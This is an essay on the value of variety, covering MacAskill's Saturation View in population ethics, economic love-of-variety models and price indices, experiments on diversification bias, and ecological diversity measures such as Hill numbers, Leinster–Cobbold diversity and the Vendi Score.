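The result is also weaker than it may sound, because it requires only that *some* excellent world be better than every world of barely positive value-bearers. In the nine-cell model, a single red experience at 0.4 is worth 0.36, which is less than the value a vast population below 0.01 can have. A commenter on Forethought's replies to readers made a similar point by comparing $10^7$ extremely good lives with $10^{20}$ barely good but distinct ones. If reach is tiny, the smaller population may well cover less of the space.

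MacAskill defends low-welfare confinement by arguing that types and distances are ethical notions from the start, so their structure should reflect that a future of barely good experiences seems a terrible loss. He also argues that the barely positive range is a tiny part of the range of welfare, and that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely positive form. Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's announcement, calls the condition an ad hoc patch and thinks barely good lives might be just as varied as excellent ones. The appendix does little to address this objection, because one of its two sufficient conditions simply limits how much of the cap barely positive worlds can reach, which is nearly what the appendix needs to prove.

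Barely good lives are harder to confine than barely good experiences, because a barely good life can contain ecstasy and agony that almost cancel out. MacAskill leans towards treating experiences and similar events as the value-bearers. He accepts that a large population of these "rollercoaster" lives could then be better than an excellent population, and doesn't find this repugnant. A commenter on Forethought's announcement argues that such lives could contain endlessly many distinct experiences, whose value would add up linearly. The caps have a finite total, so the value cannot keep adding up this way.

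### Gambles and the hard ceiling

A theory is fanatical if, for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability, however small, a gamble with that probability of a large enough prize is better. The total view is fanatical when combined with expected value. A theory that bounds value at $V_{max}$ avoids this, because a chance $p$ of any prize and nothing otherwise is worth at most $p\,V_{max}$. A guarantee of outcome $B$ is therefore better whenever $p < V(B)/V_{max}$.

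The protection depends on how close the guaranteed outcome's value is to the maximum. In the nine-cell model, a guaranteed world worth 8 beats any gamble whose chance of success is below 8/9. But when reach is tiny and saturation is soft, the maximum is enormous. If a paradise on ten thousand planets were worth a trillionth of the maximum, a two-in-a-trillion chance of a nearly perfect world would be better.

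One argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades, each of which multiplies total welfare by 10 and the chance of getting it by 0.999. Every trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. MacAskill says his view gives a principled place to stop, the point at which ten times the welfare can only mean more of what already exists in abundance. In the nine-cell model, if total welfare starts at 72, spread equally over the outer types, the first three trades raise expected value and the fourth lowers it.

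A commenter on Forethought's summary asks why there should be a hard ceiling when a logarithm also has diminishing returns. A logarithm would stop this sequence too, though only after about a thousand trades, when the chance has fallen to 37 percent. But it has no upper limit, so a large enough prize would justify any gamble, and enough barely positive lives in a single cell would outweigh any excellent world. MacAskill's independent reason for a ceiling is that there is only so much terrain to illuminate. That supports a finite cap on total value, but not a cap on the value at each location. For that he relies on the intuition that no number of replicas could be better than a sufficiently excellent and varied world. The commenter doesn't share it, and thinks a new happy person adds something however many similar people exist.

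### Infinite worlds

On the total view, if the universe contains infinitely many happy lives, ending a famine leaves total welfare unchanged. If it also contains infinitely many miserable lives, total welfare is undefined. One proposed remedy is to add up welfare within ever larger regions of space, but this implies that moving identical happy planets an inch closer together can make up for adding any finite number of dystopias.

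The Saturation View gives no weight to where or when an experience occurs. The appendix defines worlds as finite, but we can let intensity be infinite. Then $\varphi$ takes its maximum value and the world still has a finite score. An endless monoculture is therefore worse than the same monoculture with a few excellent lives of very different types.

Like any bounded function, the Saturation View has trouble with an infinite universe, which may already hold every type at its maximum value. A commenter on Forethought's replies points out that nothing we did could then add value, whereas under a separable theory a local change can still be good. MacAskill concedes in the draft that we may well live in such a universe.

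His preferred remedy is to measure intensity in hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. One more good experience in a saturated region then improves the world by an infinitesimal amount, which lets us rank our options. But if an agent gives any ordinary probability to an unsaturated universe, a non-infinitesimal gain there outweighs every infinitesimal one. Its choices would then depend almost entirely on the possibility that the universe is unsaturated, even if it thought that unlikely.

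### Who pays for variety

Thornley objected that variety harms some people and benefits nobody, and in the nine-cell model the harm can be large. A world where eight people all have lives of one edge type at welfare 9 is worth 5.54. If the same eight people instead have lives of eight different types at welfare 2, the world is worth 5.59, so it ranks higher although everyone has lost most of their welfare. With soft saturation this would not happen to eight people, but it would still happen to a large enough population.

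MacAskill gives up Pareto but keeps a restricted version, under which raising someone's welfare always improves the world if nobody's type changes. Lammens objects that the intuition behind the Saturation View counts variety twice, because welfare levels already reflect any loss people suffer from sameness. If he is right, the main reason left to accept the view is that it helps with the other paradoxes.

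Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised the worry about tycoons from the previous section. MacAskill concedes that this can happen, but adds that inequality of wellbeing is never good when variety is held fixed. If that means keeping everyone's type the same, the claim is too strong, because the less equal world was better in the red experience example.

He also concedes that, with whole lives as the value-bearers, the view favours people with very unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones, even when the unusual people gain less. This is a major reason he prefers experiences as the value-bearers. That reduces the problem, because people with unusual lives still have many ordinary experiences, but a novel experience still has priority over a common one. A commenter on Forethought's summary gives an extreme case in which the first experience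 of eating an M&M outweighs bliss for any number of people, if the world already holds enough bliss of that kind.

### Cheap suffering

The same diminishing returns apply to suffering. Suppose a nine-cell world contains 10,000 lives of one corner type, each at welfare −4. Adding 10,000 more lowers the world's value by only 0.0002. One new life at welfare 0.005 adds about 0.005 if the central cell has no positive intensity yet. On this view, adding 10,000 more terrible lives and one barely pleasant one therefore improves the world. MacAskill calls this the cheap suffering problem and regards the difficulties with very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view.

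Adding up suffering without limit would avoid the problem but bring back fanaticism. A certain billion galaxies of suffering would then be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with an extremely small risk of very many lives slightly below neutral. MacAskill also argues that every theory with a limit on badness has a similar problem under uncertainty. If we don't know whether the universe is empty or already full of suffering, such a theory can recommend a policy that adds one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion terrible lives if it is full. We must therefore accept fanaticism, accept recommendations like this one, or stop maximizing expected value.

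He mitigates this by setting an astronomical limit on badness, so that additional suffering counts for little only when there are vast numbers of near-copies, where our intuitions may be unreliable. Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's announcement, replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also gets its force from enormous populations, so it is fair to judge the Saturation View by what it implies about them. He adds that torture is no less bad for the victim because similar torture has happened before. The mitigation also fails if the universe is infinite and varied, because every kind of suffering would already be at its limit.

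Counting all bad experiences as one type would not help, because they would share one limit and each kind would make every other kind count for less. A commenter on Forethought's replies sees a more immediate consequence, that the view could give less weight to the suffering of factory-farmed animals than their advocates usually do.

### A structure fitted to the answers

The theory leaves seven things to choose: the distance, the measure, the functions $f$, $\kappa$ and $\varphi$, the reach, and the cap density. MacAskill does not estimate any of them for real experiences. Cosmos Institute objects that his map of types rests on intuitions, and the same objection applies to all seven choices. MacAskill's defence is that we should adjust a theory and our considered judgements until they fit each other, which is how philosophers usually test theories of value.

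That defence is reasonable, but it limits how much the theory's successes support it. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because MacAskill included a condition that rules it out. Cases he did not design it for, such as suffering that takes few resources to produce and people with unusual lives, are a better test, and the view does worse on them.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved further impossibility results, which the view avoids only by rejecting the principle that some fixed benefit to well-off people outweighs a small loss at any low welfare level, whatever the background. The view rejects this principle because no benefit adds much value near the ceiling. MacAskill replaces it with a principle that applies only where the relevant region is far from saturated.

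Cosmos Institute also argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth valuing by living differently, and no theorist can calculate the answer in advance. If this is right, it counts equally against the total view and the Saturation View, since both rank futures from a fixed list of what is good. The argument doesn't show that a world of excellent copies would be as good as a varied one once the discoveries were complete.

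## Love of variety in economic theory

MacAskill puts no numbers on the functions in the Saturation View. Since the 1970s, economists have worked with a much simpler objective that also rewards variety. They estimate its one main parameter from prices and purchases, and have used the objective to calculate the monetary value of new varieties.

### Convex preferences

A person's preferences are convex if, whenever two bundles of goods are equally good, every mixture of the two is at least as good as either. They are strictly convex if every mixture is better. Dixit and Stiglitz (1977), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, give the simplest case of a consumer who is indifferent between one unit of one good and one unit of another but prefers half a unit of each. In their view, standard demand theory therefore already included a taste for variety.

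If the value of an allocation is the plain sum of its items' worth, a mixture of two equally good types is as good as either type alone, so the preferences are convex but not strictly convex. Strict convexity guarantees that a mixture is better than both extremes only when the extremes are equally good, so the best allocation can still leave out a type that is much worse than another.

### The constant-elasticity formula

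Dixit and Stiglitz wanted to know how many products an economy should make when each has a set-up cost. Making fewer products saves resources but leaves less variety. They scored the amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the products by

$$V = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures how readily the consumer swaps one product for another. If $\sigma$ is 5 and one product's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, the consumer buys about 5 percent less of it relative to the other. The outer power doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes $V$ double when every amount doubles, so a 10 percent rise in $V$ is worth as much as a 10 percent larger budget.

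Suppose every product has the same price $p$ and the consumer spends a fixed sum $E$. The best plan buys $E/(np)$ of each, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$V = \frac{E}{p}\, n^{1/\rho - 1} = \frac{E}{p}\, n^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Doubling the number of varieties therefore multiplies $V$ by $2^{1/(\sigma-1)}$. The gain is about 41 percent at an elasticity $\sigma$ of 3, 19 percent at 5 and under 4 percent at 20.

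To bring in the running example, we can multiply each term of the sum by the type's worth. The best amounts are then proportional to worth raised to the power $\sigma$:

| Elasticity | A | B | C | Plain sum of worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the square-root rule) | 46 | 37 | 17 | 896 |
| 5 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 946 |
| 20 | 89 | 11 | 0.003 | 989 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 999.5 |
| Infinite | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

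As the elasticity $\sigma$ rises, the ratio of A to B, $(10/9)^\sigma$, grows without limit, so the allocation approaches the uniform outcome. Every type still gets something at any finite elasticity, though C's share is negligible when the elasticity is 20.

With a single elasticity, A is no closer a substitute for B than for C. Dixit and Stiglitz concede that this is restrictive, since similar products usually substitute for each other better than dissimilar ones. Their full model has two levels, with a group of products that are good substitutes for each other and poor substitutes for everything else. If we put A and B in one group with an elasticity of 20 between them, and set an elasticity of 2 between the group and C, the best allocation is about 66 units of A, 8 of B and 26 of C. Most of B's share goes to A and C. Someone still has to decide which products to group together.

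Set-up costs limit variety even when all products are equally good. Suppose each product takes 2 resource units to set up and 1 more for every unit made. With a budget of 100, the best plan is to make 25 products at an elasticity of 2, 10 at an elasticity of 5, and one at an elasticity of 50. Dixit and Stiglitz found that, at a constant elasticity, competing firms offer as many products as the best plan in which no firm makes a loss, and fewer than the best plan overall. Many economists had presumed that such markets produce too much variety.

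### One consumer who wants variety, or many who differ

Older models explained variety through differences between people. In Harold Hotelling's model, consumers are spread along a line, such as a street or a scale of sweetness, and each prefers a product close to their own position. Kelvin Lancaster described products as bundles of characteristics that different consumers want in different proportions. Dixit and Stiglitz called such approaches indirect, but allowed that their own formula could describe either different consumers using different products or each consumer diversifying.

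Love of variety can mean that each person wants a mixture or that different people want different goods, and the difference matters when a planner can choose who exists. Suppose 50 people get 10 points from a unit of A and 6 from a unit of C, while another 50 get the reverse, and each receives one unit. Giving everyone A yields 800 points, and giving each person their favourite yields 1,000. But a hundred people who all prefer A also yield 1,000, and the planner saves the cost of setting up production of C. Making people identical therefore removes the reason for variety if variety only serves different tastes, but not if each person wants a mixture.

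Conley and Driskill (2011) favour the interpretation that demand for variety comes from differences between people. In the constant-elasticity formula, one consumer buys a little of every product on sale, however many there are. Conley and Driskill argue that a widely used version with a continuum of products is a reasonable limit of a large finite economy only if consumers differ and each buys a bounded number of goods. If they are right, the elasticity that economists estimate from market data may be a poor measure of how much any one person values variety.

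### Estimating the gains from new varieties

An ordinary price index compares the prices of products on sale in two years, so it misses the benefit of products that only the later year has. Robert Feenstra published a correction in 1994 that follows from the constant-elasticity formula. Let $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ be the shares of spending, in the earlier and later year, that go to products on sale in both. The corrected index is

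$$\text{conventional index} \times \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

If no product disappears and new ones take 10 percent of spending, the ratio is 0.9. At an elasticity of 5, the true cost of living is then 2.6 percent lower than the conventional index shows. It is 5.1 percent lower at an elasticity of 3 and 0.6 percent lower at 20. The method needs no survey of what people like about the new products, because their share of spending shows how much buyers want them. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists estimate from how purchases respond to prices.

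Broda and Weinstein (2006), in *Globalization and the Gains from Variety*, applied this approach to American imports between 1972 and 2001. They found that the conventional import price index overstated the rise in prices by 28 percent over the period, or 1.2 percentage points a year. They valued the wider choice at 2.6 percent of GDP, far less than 28 percent because imports are a small part of what Americans buy. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the number of imported varieties more than tripled over those years, and consumers would have paid about $260 billion a year to have the 2001 selection instead of the 1972 one. An estimate based on imports alone is too high if the new imports drove some domestic products off the market.

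Producers can also gain from variety in the goods they use as inputs. In *From Groundnuts to Globalization*, Broda, Greenfield and Weinstein (2006) estimated the effect of new imports in about 4,000 markets per country. They attributed 15 percent of productivity growth in the typical country to these imports. The median share in developing countries was a quarter.

The gains from variety are unevenly spread, which a formula with one representative consumer does not show. Xavier Jaravel's study of American retail, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, found that richer households saw a larger increase in product variety between 2004 and 2013. Annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. Jaravel attributes this to firms introducing more products where demand was growing, which increased competition and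 held down the prices of existing products.

All these figures depend on how products are classified, so they share the relabelling problem of any rule with diminishing returns within types. Trade statistics record product codes and countries of origin, so "Gambian groundnuts" count as one variety, and a second Gambian exporter with a better groundnut adds nothing to the count. If officials split every code in two, the count would double, and at an elasticity of 5 the formula would give a gain of 19 percent even though consumption had not changed. Narrower categories contain closer substitutes, so a new estimate of the elasticity would be higher, which would remove part of this false gain.

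Mohler (2008), in a paper also called *Globalization and the Gains from Variety*, reinterpreted Feenstra's ratios so that the result would not depend on how economists define a variety. The estimated American gain between 1990 and 2006 still ranged from 0.4 to 4.4 percent of GDP, depending on the specification. Given that range, Broda and Weinstein's 2.6 percent is a rough estimate at best.

### New products and the ceiling on welfare

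Feenstra's correction turns a new product into an equivalent sum of money, but Philip Trammell thinks that no such sum exists for some products. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility rises with consumption towards an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. If utility depended on a single quantity called consumption, modern consumption would have to be more than infinite. To exclude any pleasure people take in being richer than others, Trammell compares middle-class people in both societies and scales up everyone's horses equally.

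The constant-elasticity formula cannot produce this result when the elasticity is above 1. At an elasticity of 5, a consumer who loses half of all products needs only 19 percent more spending to be as well off as before. Growth models have commonly used an elasticity above 1 since Paul Romer's 1990 model. In Trammell's alternative the elasticity is below 1, so no quantity of some goods can make up for lacking the others.

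A special case of his formula, with an elasticity of one half, shows the effect. If $N$ products have a price of 1 each and the consumer spends $C$, where $C$ is at least $N$, utility is

$$U = N - \frac{N^2}{C}.$$

With one product, utility approaches but never reaches 1. With two, the limit is 2, and a budget of 5 gives 1.2, more than any budget could give with one product. A new product raises the limit, while more spending only brings utility closer to it. The Saturation View's caps work similarly, except that the total over all types is finite, while in Trammell's model welfare per person can grow without bound if new products keep coming.

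Trammell counts only products different enough from existing ones to raise the ceiling on utility. A loaf twice the usual size doesn't count, because a consumer could buy two ordinary loaves instead. He accepts that many real goods are close substitutes, so $N$, the number of products he counts, is much smaller than the number of items in a shop and can't be found by counting the entries in a customs list.

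Trammell concludes in the abstract of his 2023 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that standard models typically understate the welfare benefits of growth. He also connects new products to a puzzle in finance. Investors seem to dislike risk so strongly that extra consumption must lose value quickly as they consume more, yet they save as if they would still value extra money when they are richer. Both behaviors make sense if extra spending has little value today but future products will give people better uses for it. Trammell does not claim that this is probably the whole explanation.

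Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, show that GDP can be a very poor measure of growth when there is a ceiling on how much people can benefit from each good. In their example, an economy first produces only food, whose productivity grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose productivity grows by 1 percent a year. As people get their fill of food, spending moves to quartets and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Without quartets, GDP would eventually be arbitrarily higher, but people would be worse off.

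Trammell and Jones measure welfare without a list of products by using the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death. It equals lifetime utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar. They use saving behaviour to estimate how fast the utility of an extra dollar changes, which lets them infer how fast lifetime utility grows. They estimate that American lifetime utility has risen about fivefold or sevenfold since 1940, depending on the data, while the usual method, with a fixed ceiling, gives about a doubling.

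These results are preliminary and fragile. Changing the assumed interest rate by one percentage point over 84 years changes the total by a factor of about 2.3. In the same baseline calculation, lifetime utility falls by half a percent a year from 1980 to 2024, even though many new products appeared in that period. The method captures the effects of medicine, freedom and the climate along with those of new goods, so even an accurate figure would not isolate the value of variety.

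### Do people enjoy the variety they choose?

A taste for mixtures may be weaker when people consume the goods on different days. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) describes the usual explanation for wanting variety, that each further orange gives less pleasure than the last. But this satiation fades, so an orange eaten a week later may be as good as the first. In that case, the elasticity of substitution between servings becomes very large, and the best plan is to eat the favourite every time.

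In an experiment that Itamar Simonson published in 1990, people chose snacks for three specific days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64 percent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 percent of those who chose one on each day. Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 students, six kinds of snack and a week between servings, and found 45 and 8 percent. They then asked those who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer something else. Of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. These students could not swap their snacks, so they had little reason to say they wanted a different one.

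People may choose variety as a precaution because they are unsure of their tastes. Read and Loewenstein let some students taste every snack before choosing, and this made no significant difference to how much variety they chose. Tasting a snack doesn't tell people what they will want in two weeks, so the students could still have been hedging against changes of mood. But 46 percent of the students who chose week by week took the same snack all three times, which suggests that moods didn't change much.

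Part of the variety people choose comes from considering choices together. On Halloween in 1993, children calling at two neighbouring houses could choose between two similar chocolate bars. All 13 children who took two bars at one house chose one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar at each house, 12 ended up with different bars, about as many as random choice would produce. Because the bars were so similar, the first group probably gave up very little for its variety. With so few children, the result shows only that it matters whether the choices are made together or separately.

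Read and Loewenstein recorded what people chose but not how much they enjoyed it. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001), in *Which Is Better*, asked people to rate pairs of audio tracks as well as choose them. Participants liked the less varied sets most, but were more likely to choose varied ones when they picked both tracks at once. Other evidence favors variety more. Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, re-analysed earlier experiments on sequences of experiences and found that variety affected enjoyment more strongly than the first analysis had suggested. They also propose that people may remember varied sequences fondly because those sequences were in fact more enjoyable. According to *Is variety the spice of life* (2011), whether variety increases enjoyment depends on how quickly people consume, which fits the satiation account.

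These experiments weaken Forethought's argument from the choice between a varied long life and endless repetition of one's best experience. That choice is made for a whole series in advance, and people who chose snacks that way asked for more variety than they later wanted. Choices of three snacks are poor evidence about a life of a million years, and Forethought stipulates that nobody would get bored. But if people struggle to set boredom aside when choosing next week's snacks, it may still influence their answers about an endless life.

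## Diversity indices from ecology

Economists infer the value of variety from what people buy or say they enjoy, while ecologists calculate variety from each species' share of a community. Ecologists have argued about the right formula since the mid-twentieth century, partly because reasonable formulas can give opposite answers about which of two communities is more diverse.

### Richness, entropy and Simpson's index

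Species richness is the number of species present, regardless of how common each one is. A wood where one species makes up 80 percent of the trees and two others make up 10 percent each is therefore as rich as a wood split equally among three species. Shannon entropy also accounts for how common each species is, so it is lower for the first wood (0.92 bits) than for the second (1.58 bits).

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed adding up the squares of the shares:

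$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i^2$$

This is the probability that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same species. It equals 1 if there is only one species and $1/n$ if $n$ species are equally common. The uneven wood scores 0.66 and the even one 0.33. Because $\lambda$ falls as diversity rises, ecologists often use $1-\lambda$, the Gini–Simpson index, which is the probability that the two individuals belong to different species.

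Suppose a third wood has two species, each with half the trees. It is less rich than the uneven wood, but its entropy (1 bit) and Gini–Simpson index (0.5 against 0.34) are both higher. In 1971 Hurlbert doubted that the term "species diversity" was still useful, and he thought that if ecologists kept it, they should at least restrict it to some function of richness and evenness.

### Why raw entropy misleads

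Jost argued in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that much of the confusion came from treating an index as an amount of diversity. He wrote that calling entropy diversity is like using the radius of a sphere in place of its volume. A community of sixteen equally common species is surely twice as diverse as one of eight, but their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits.

The error becomes serious when ecologists compare values. If a community of 1,000 equally common species loses 900 of them, its entropy falls by only a third and its Gini–Simpson index by less than 1 percent.

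Jost imagined two communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with fifty equally common bird species and no species shared between them. A popular measure of similarity divides the communities' average diversity by the diversity of the two pooled together. The result here should be 0.5, since each community has half of the pooled species. Measuring diversity by richness does give 0.5, but Shannon entropy gives 0.85 and the Gini–Simpson index gives 0.99, which would suggest that the communities are almost the same.

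Jost found the same distortion in real data on 11,696 fruit-feeding butterflies from a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer of the forest, canopy or understorey, as in the other. The Gini–Simpson index still gave a similarity of 0.95 between the layers. After Jost converted the index to an amount of diversity, the similarity was 0.59, close to the minimum of 0.5.

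### Hill numbers

To convert an index, we ask how many equally common species would give the same value. For the uneven wood, $\lambda$ is 0.66, and $D$ equally common species have $\lambda = 1/D$, so $D$ is about 1.5. This is the effective number of types. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, showed that richness, Shannon entropy and Simpson's index all lead to members of one family, now called Hill numbers:

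$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ sets how much rare species count. At order 0, every species present contributes 1 to the sum, so $D_0$ is richness. At order 2, squaring makes small shares almost negligible, and $D_2$ is $1/\lambda$. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. As $q$ grows toward infinity, $D_q$ approaches one divided by the largest share.

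| Shares | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

The uneven wood is more diverse than the half-and-half wood at orders below about 0.85 and less diverse above that. A graph of $D_q$ against $q$ is called a diversity profile. When two profiles cross, the ranking depends on how much weight rare species get. According to Leinster and the mathematical biologist Christina Cobbold, the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs of sites in one survey of seabed animals off Norway.

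Hill numbers also satisfy the replication principle. If N communities have equal size, equal diversity and no species in common, the pooled community is N times as diverse as each one. For example, two such woods with 1.5 effective species each have 3 in total. Entropy and the Gini–Simpson index don't satisfy this principle, which is why they gave the wrong result for the birds. Tuomisto (2017), in *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity*, goes further and defines diversity as the effective number of types. By that definition, the older indices measure something else.

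Jost prefers order 1 because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency, while lower orders favour rare species and higher orders favour common ones. This is a good reason to use order 1 for a neutral summary of a community, but a weaker reason to use it in an objective, whose designer may want to favour rare types.

The economists' constant-elasticity formula turns out to contain a Hill number. If all types are worth the same and a budget $E$ buys amounts in shares $p_i$ at a price of 1, then

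$$V = E\,\big(D_\rho\big)^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \tfrac{1}{\sigma}.$$

This is the earlier formula for $n$ equally used varieties, with the effective number in place of $n$. An elasticity of 2 corresponds to order 0.5, and an elasticity of 5 to order 0.8. A consumer's willingness to substitute one product for another therefore also determines how much rare products count.

Unlike entropy, effective numbers are often not concave, and the ecologist C. J. Keylock objected that the average diversity of several communities could then exceed their pooled diversity. Jost avoids this by averaging the entropies and then converting the result to an effective number. This works for measurement, but when an objective adds an effective number to worth, the best plan can still change abruptly. Suppose a planner has only A and C, treats them as unrelated, and maximizes the average worth per unit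 plus $w$ times the order-2 effective number. The best plan is all A until $w$ reaches about 1.66, then jumps to 29 percent C. If the planner used entropy instead, C's share would rise smoothly with $w$.

### Adding similarity

Hill wanted effective numbers to double when each species is split into two equal groups, such as males and females. This is a sensible test of consistency, but it also shows the relabelling problem, since anyone can double a community's measured diversity by changing the list of types. Hill numbers treat different types as having nothing in common, so six species of barnacle count as just as diverse as six dramatically different species. Leinster and Cobbold (2012) note in *Measuring diversity* that this amazes non-specialists.

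Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, had already included differences between individuals. His measure, now called quadratic entropy, is the average difference between two individuals drawn at random:

$$Q = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between types $i$ and $j$. For equal thirds of A, B and C, $Q$ is 0.42. If every two different types have distance 1, $Q$ is the Gini–Simpson index. Like that index, $Q$ is not an effective number.

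Leinster and Cobbold supply the effective numbers. Let $Z_{ij}$ be the similarity between types $i$ and $j$. The ordinariness of type $i$ is its average similarity to a randomly drawn individual:

$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

This is the crowding score from earlier, divided by the total stock. Diversity is one divided by the average ordinariness in the community, and the order $q$ determines which kind of average:

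$$D_q^Z = \Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

When A, B and C each make up a third of the mixture, the ordinariness of A is (1 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or 0.67. B also has 0.67, and C has 0.4. The average is 0.578, so the diversity of order 2 is 1/0.578, or 1.73 effective types, where a Hill number would give 3. Diversity of order 2 equals $1/(1-Q)$ whenever distance is one minus similarity. The diversity is 1.83 at order 0, 1.78 at order 1 and 1.50 at infinite order. A result a little below 2 is reasonable because the mixture contains two near-duplicates and one different type, and the near-duplicates make up two-thirds of it.

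Relabelling no longer changes the diversity if duplicates have similarity 1. If somebody lists A as A1 and A2, with a sixth of the stock each, the order-2 Hill number rises from 3 to 3.6. In the new formula, A1 and A2 have the same ordinariness as A had, and their shares add up to A's share, so the diversity is still 1.73. Small errors of judgement also change the result only slightly, because the formula is continuous. In Leinster and Cobbold's example, a species with 60 percent of a community turns out to be two species of 30 percent each. If we treat these as unrelated, the diversity of infinite order rises from 1.67 to 3.33. With a similarity of 0.9 between them, it rises only to 1.75.

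At order 2, diversity is one divided by the expected similarity of a random pair, so we can estimate it without a list of types. A microbiologist, for example, can draw random pairs of microbes and compare their DNA without sorting them into species.

Accounting for similarity between species can reverse which of two communities ranks as more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed counts of six butterfly species in an Ecuadorian rainforest. If the species are treated as having nothing in common, the canopy has 3.7 effective species at order 2 and the understorey has 3.2. But 72 percent of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus, compared with 41 percent in the understorey. With the earlier similarity of 0.5 between species of the same genus, the canopy falls to 2.4 and the understorey to 2.8. Leinster and Cobbold say they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but at order 2 any value above about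 0.2 also reverses the ranking.

### One allocation that is best at every order

Although the orders rank communities differently, for any symmetric set of similarities at least one allocation maximizes diversity at every order, and the maximum is the same number at each. Leinster (2009) proved this in *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity*, and Leinster and Meckes (2015) give a simpler proof in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*.

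The proof uses the fact that diversity falls or stays constant as the order rises, and stays constant only if all the types present are equally ordinary. Suppose an allocation maximizes diversity at some order between 0 and 1. Its types must be equally ordinary, because otherwise moving a little of the stock from the most ordinary type to the least ordinary would raise diversity. Its diversity profile is therefore flat. Any other allocation has no higher diversity at that order, and its diversity can't rise as the order does, so it has no higher diversity at any larger order either. Repeating this argument for orders closer and closer to 0 and taking a limit covers all orders.

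In the running example, the best allocation is (25.7, 25.7, 48.6). Each type then has an ordinariness of 0.537, and the diversity is 1.86 at every order.

By the theorem, the same mixture is most diverse at every order, so someone who cares only about diversity need not choose an order. The order can still change which of two other mixtures is more diverse. It also affects the best mixture when the types differ in worth, as the different allocations at elasticities of 2 and 5 showed.

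If the similarity matrix is not symmetric, the maximum diversity and the shares that achieve it can depend on the order. Leinster and Meckes give an example with two species, in which the first has similarity one half to the second and the second has similarity zero to the first. At order 2 the maximum diversity is 1.6, reached with equal shares. At infinite order it is 1.5, reached when the first species has a share of one third and the second two thirds. Asymmetric similarity matrices arise, for instance, in some measures that use evolutionary trees.

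The best mixture can also leave out some species, just as maximizing Rao's index can leave out types that lie between others. Leinster and Meckes defend this with the example of a forest of one oak species and ten pine species, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species makes the forest even more dominated by pines, so removing it should raise diversity. If the similarities come from a family tree, as those of A, B and C could, every species that differs from the others has some share of the best mixture.

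Finding the best mixture is hard in general, because the known method checks every subset of the species. It took a few seconds on a laptop for 25 species, but each additional species doubles the number of subsets.

### The Vendi Score

Machine-learning researchers often have a sample of images, molecules or texts and no list of types. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the effective number to this case. The user supplies a similarity function, which fills an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarities between the $n$ items. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to one. Roughly, each is the share of the sample that lies along one of several independent directions. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

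$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If they have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$.

One unit each of A, B and C gives eigenvalues of about 0.64, 0.33 and 0.03 and a score of 2.15, compared with 1.78 for the Leinster–Cobbold diversity of the same order. The two formulas treat partial similarity differently. At order 2, the eigenvalue formula equals the Leinster–Cobbold formula with every similarity squared, so a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.81 and a similarity of 0.1 as 0.01.

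Friedman and Dieng use eigenvalues mainly because they reflect correlations between features. In their toy setting, items have a shape and a colour, and two items have similarity 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 otherwise. Suppose one sample has two blue circles and two red squares, and another has a blue circle, a blue square, a red circle and a red square. In both samples, each item has an average similarity of 0.5 to its own sample, so the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 2. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first sample and 2.83 for the second, in which shape and colour vary independently.

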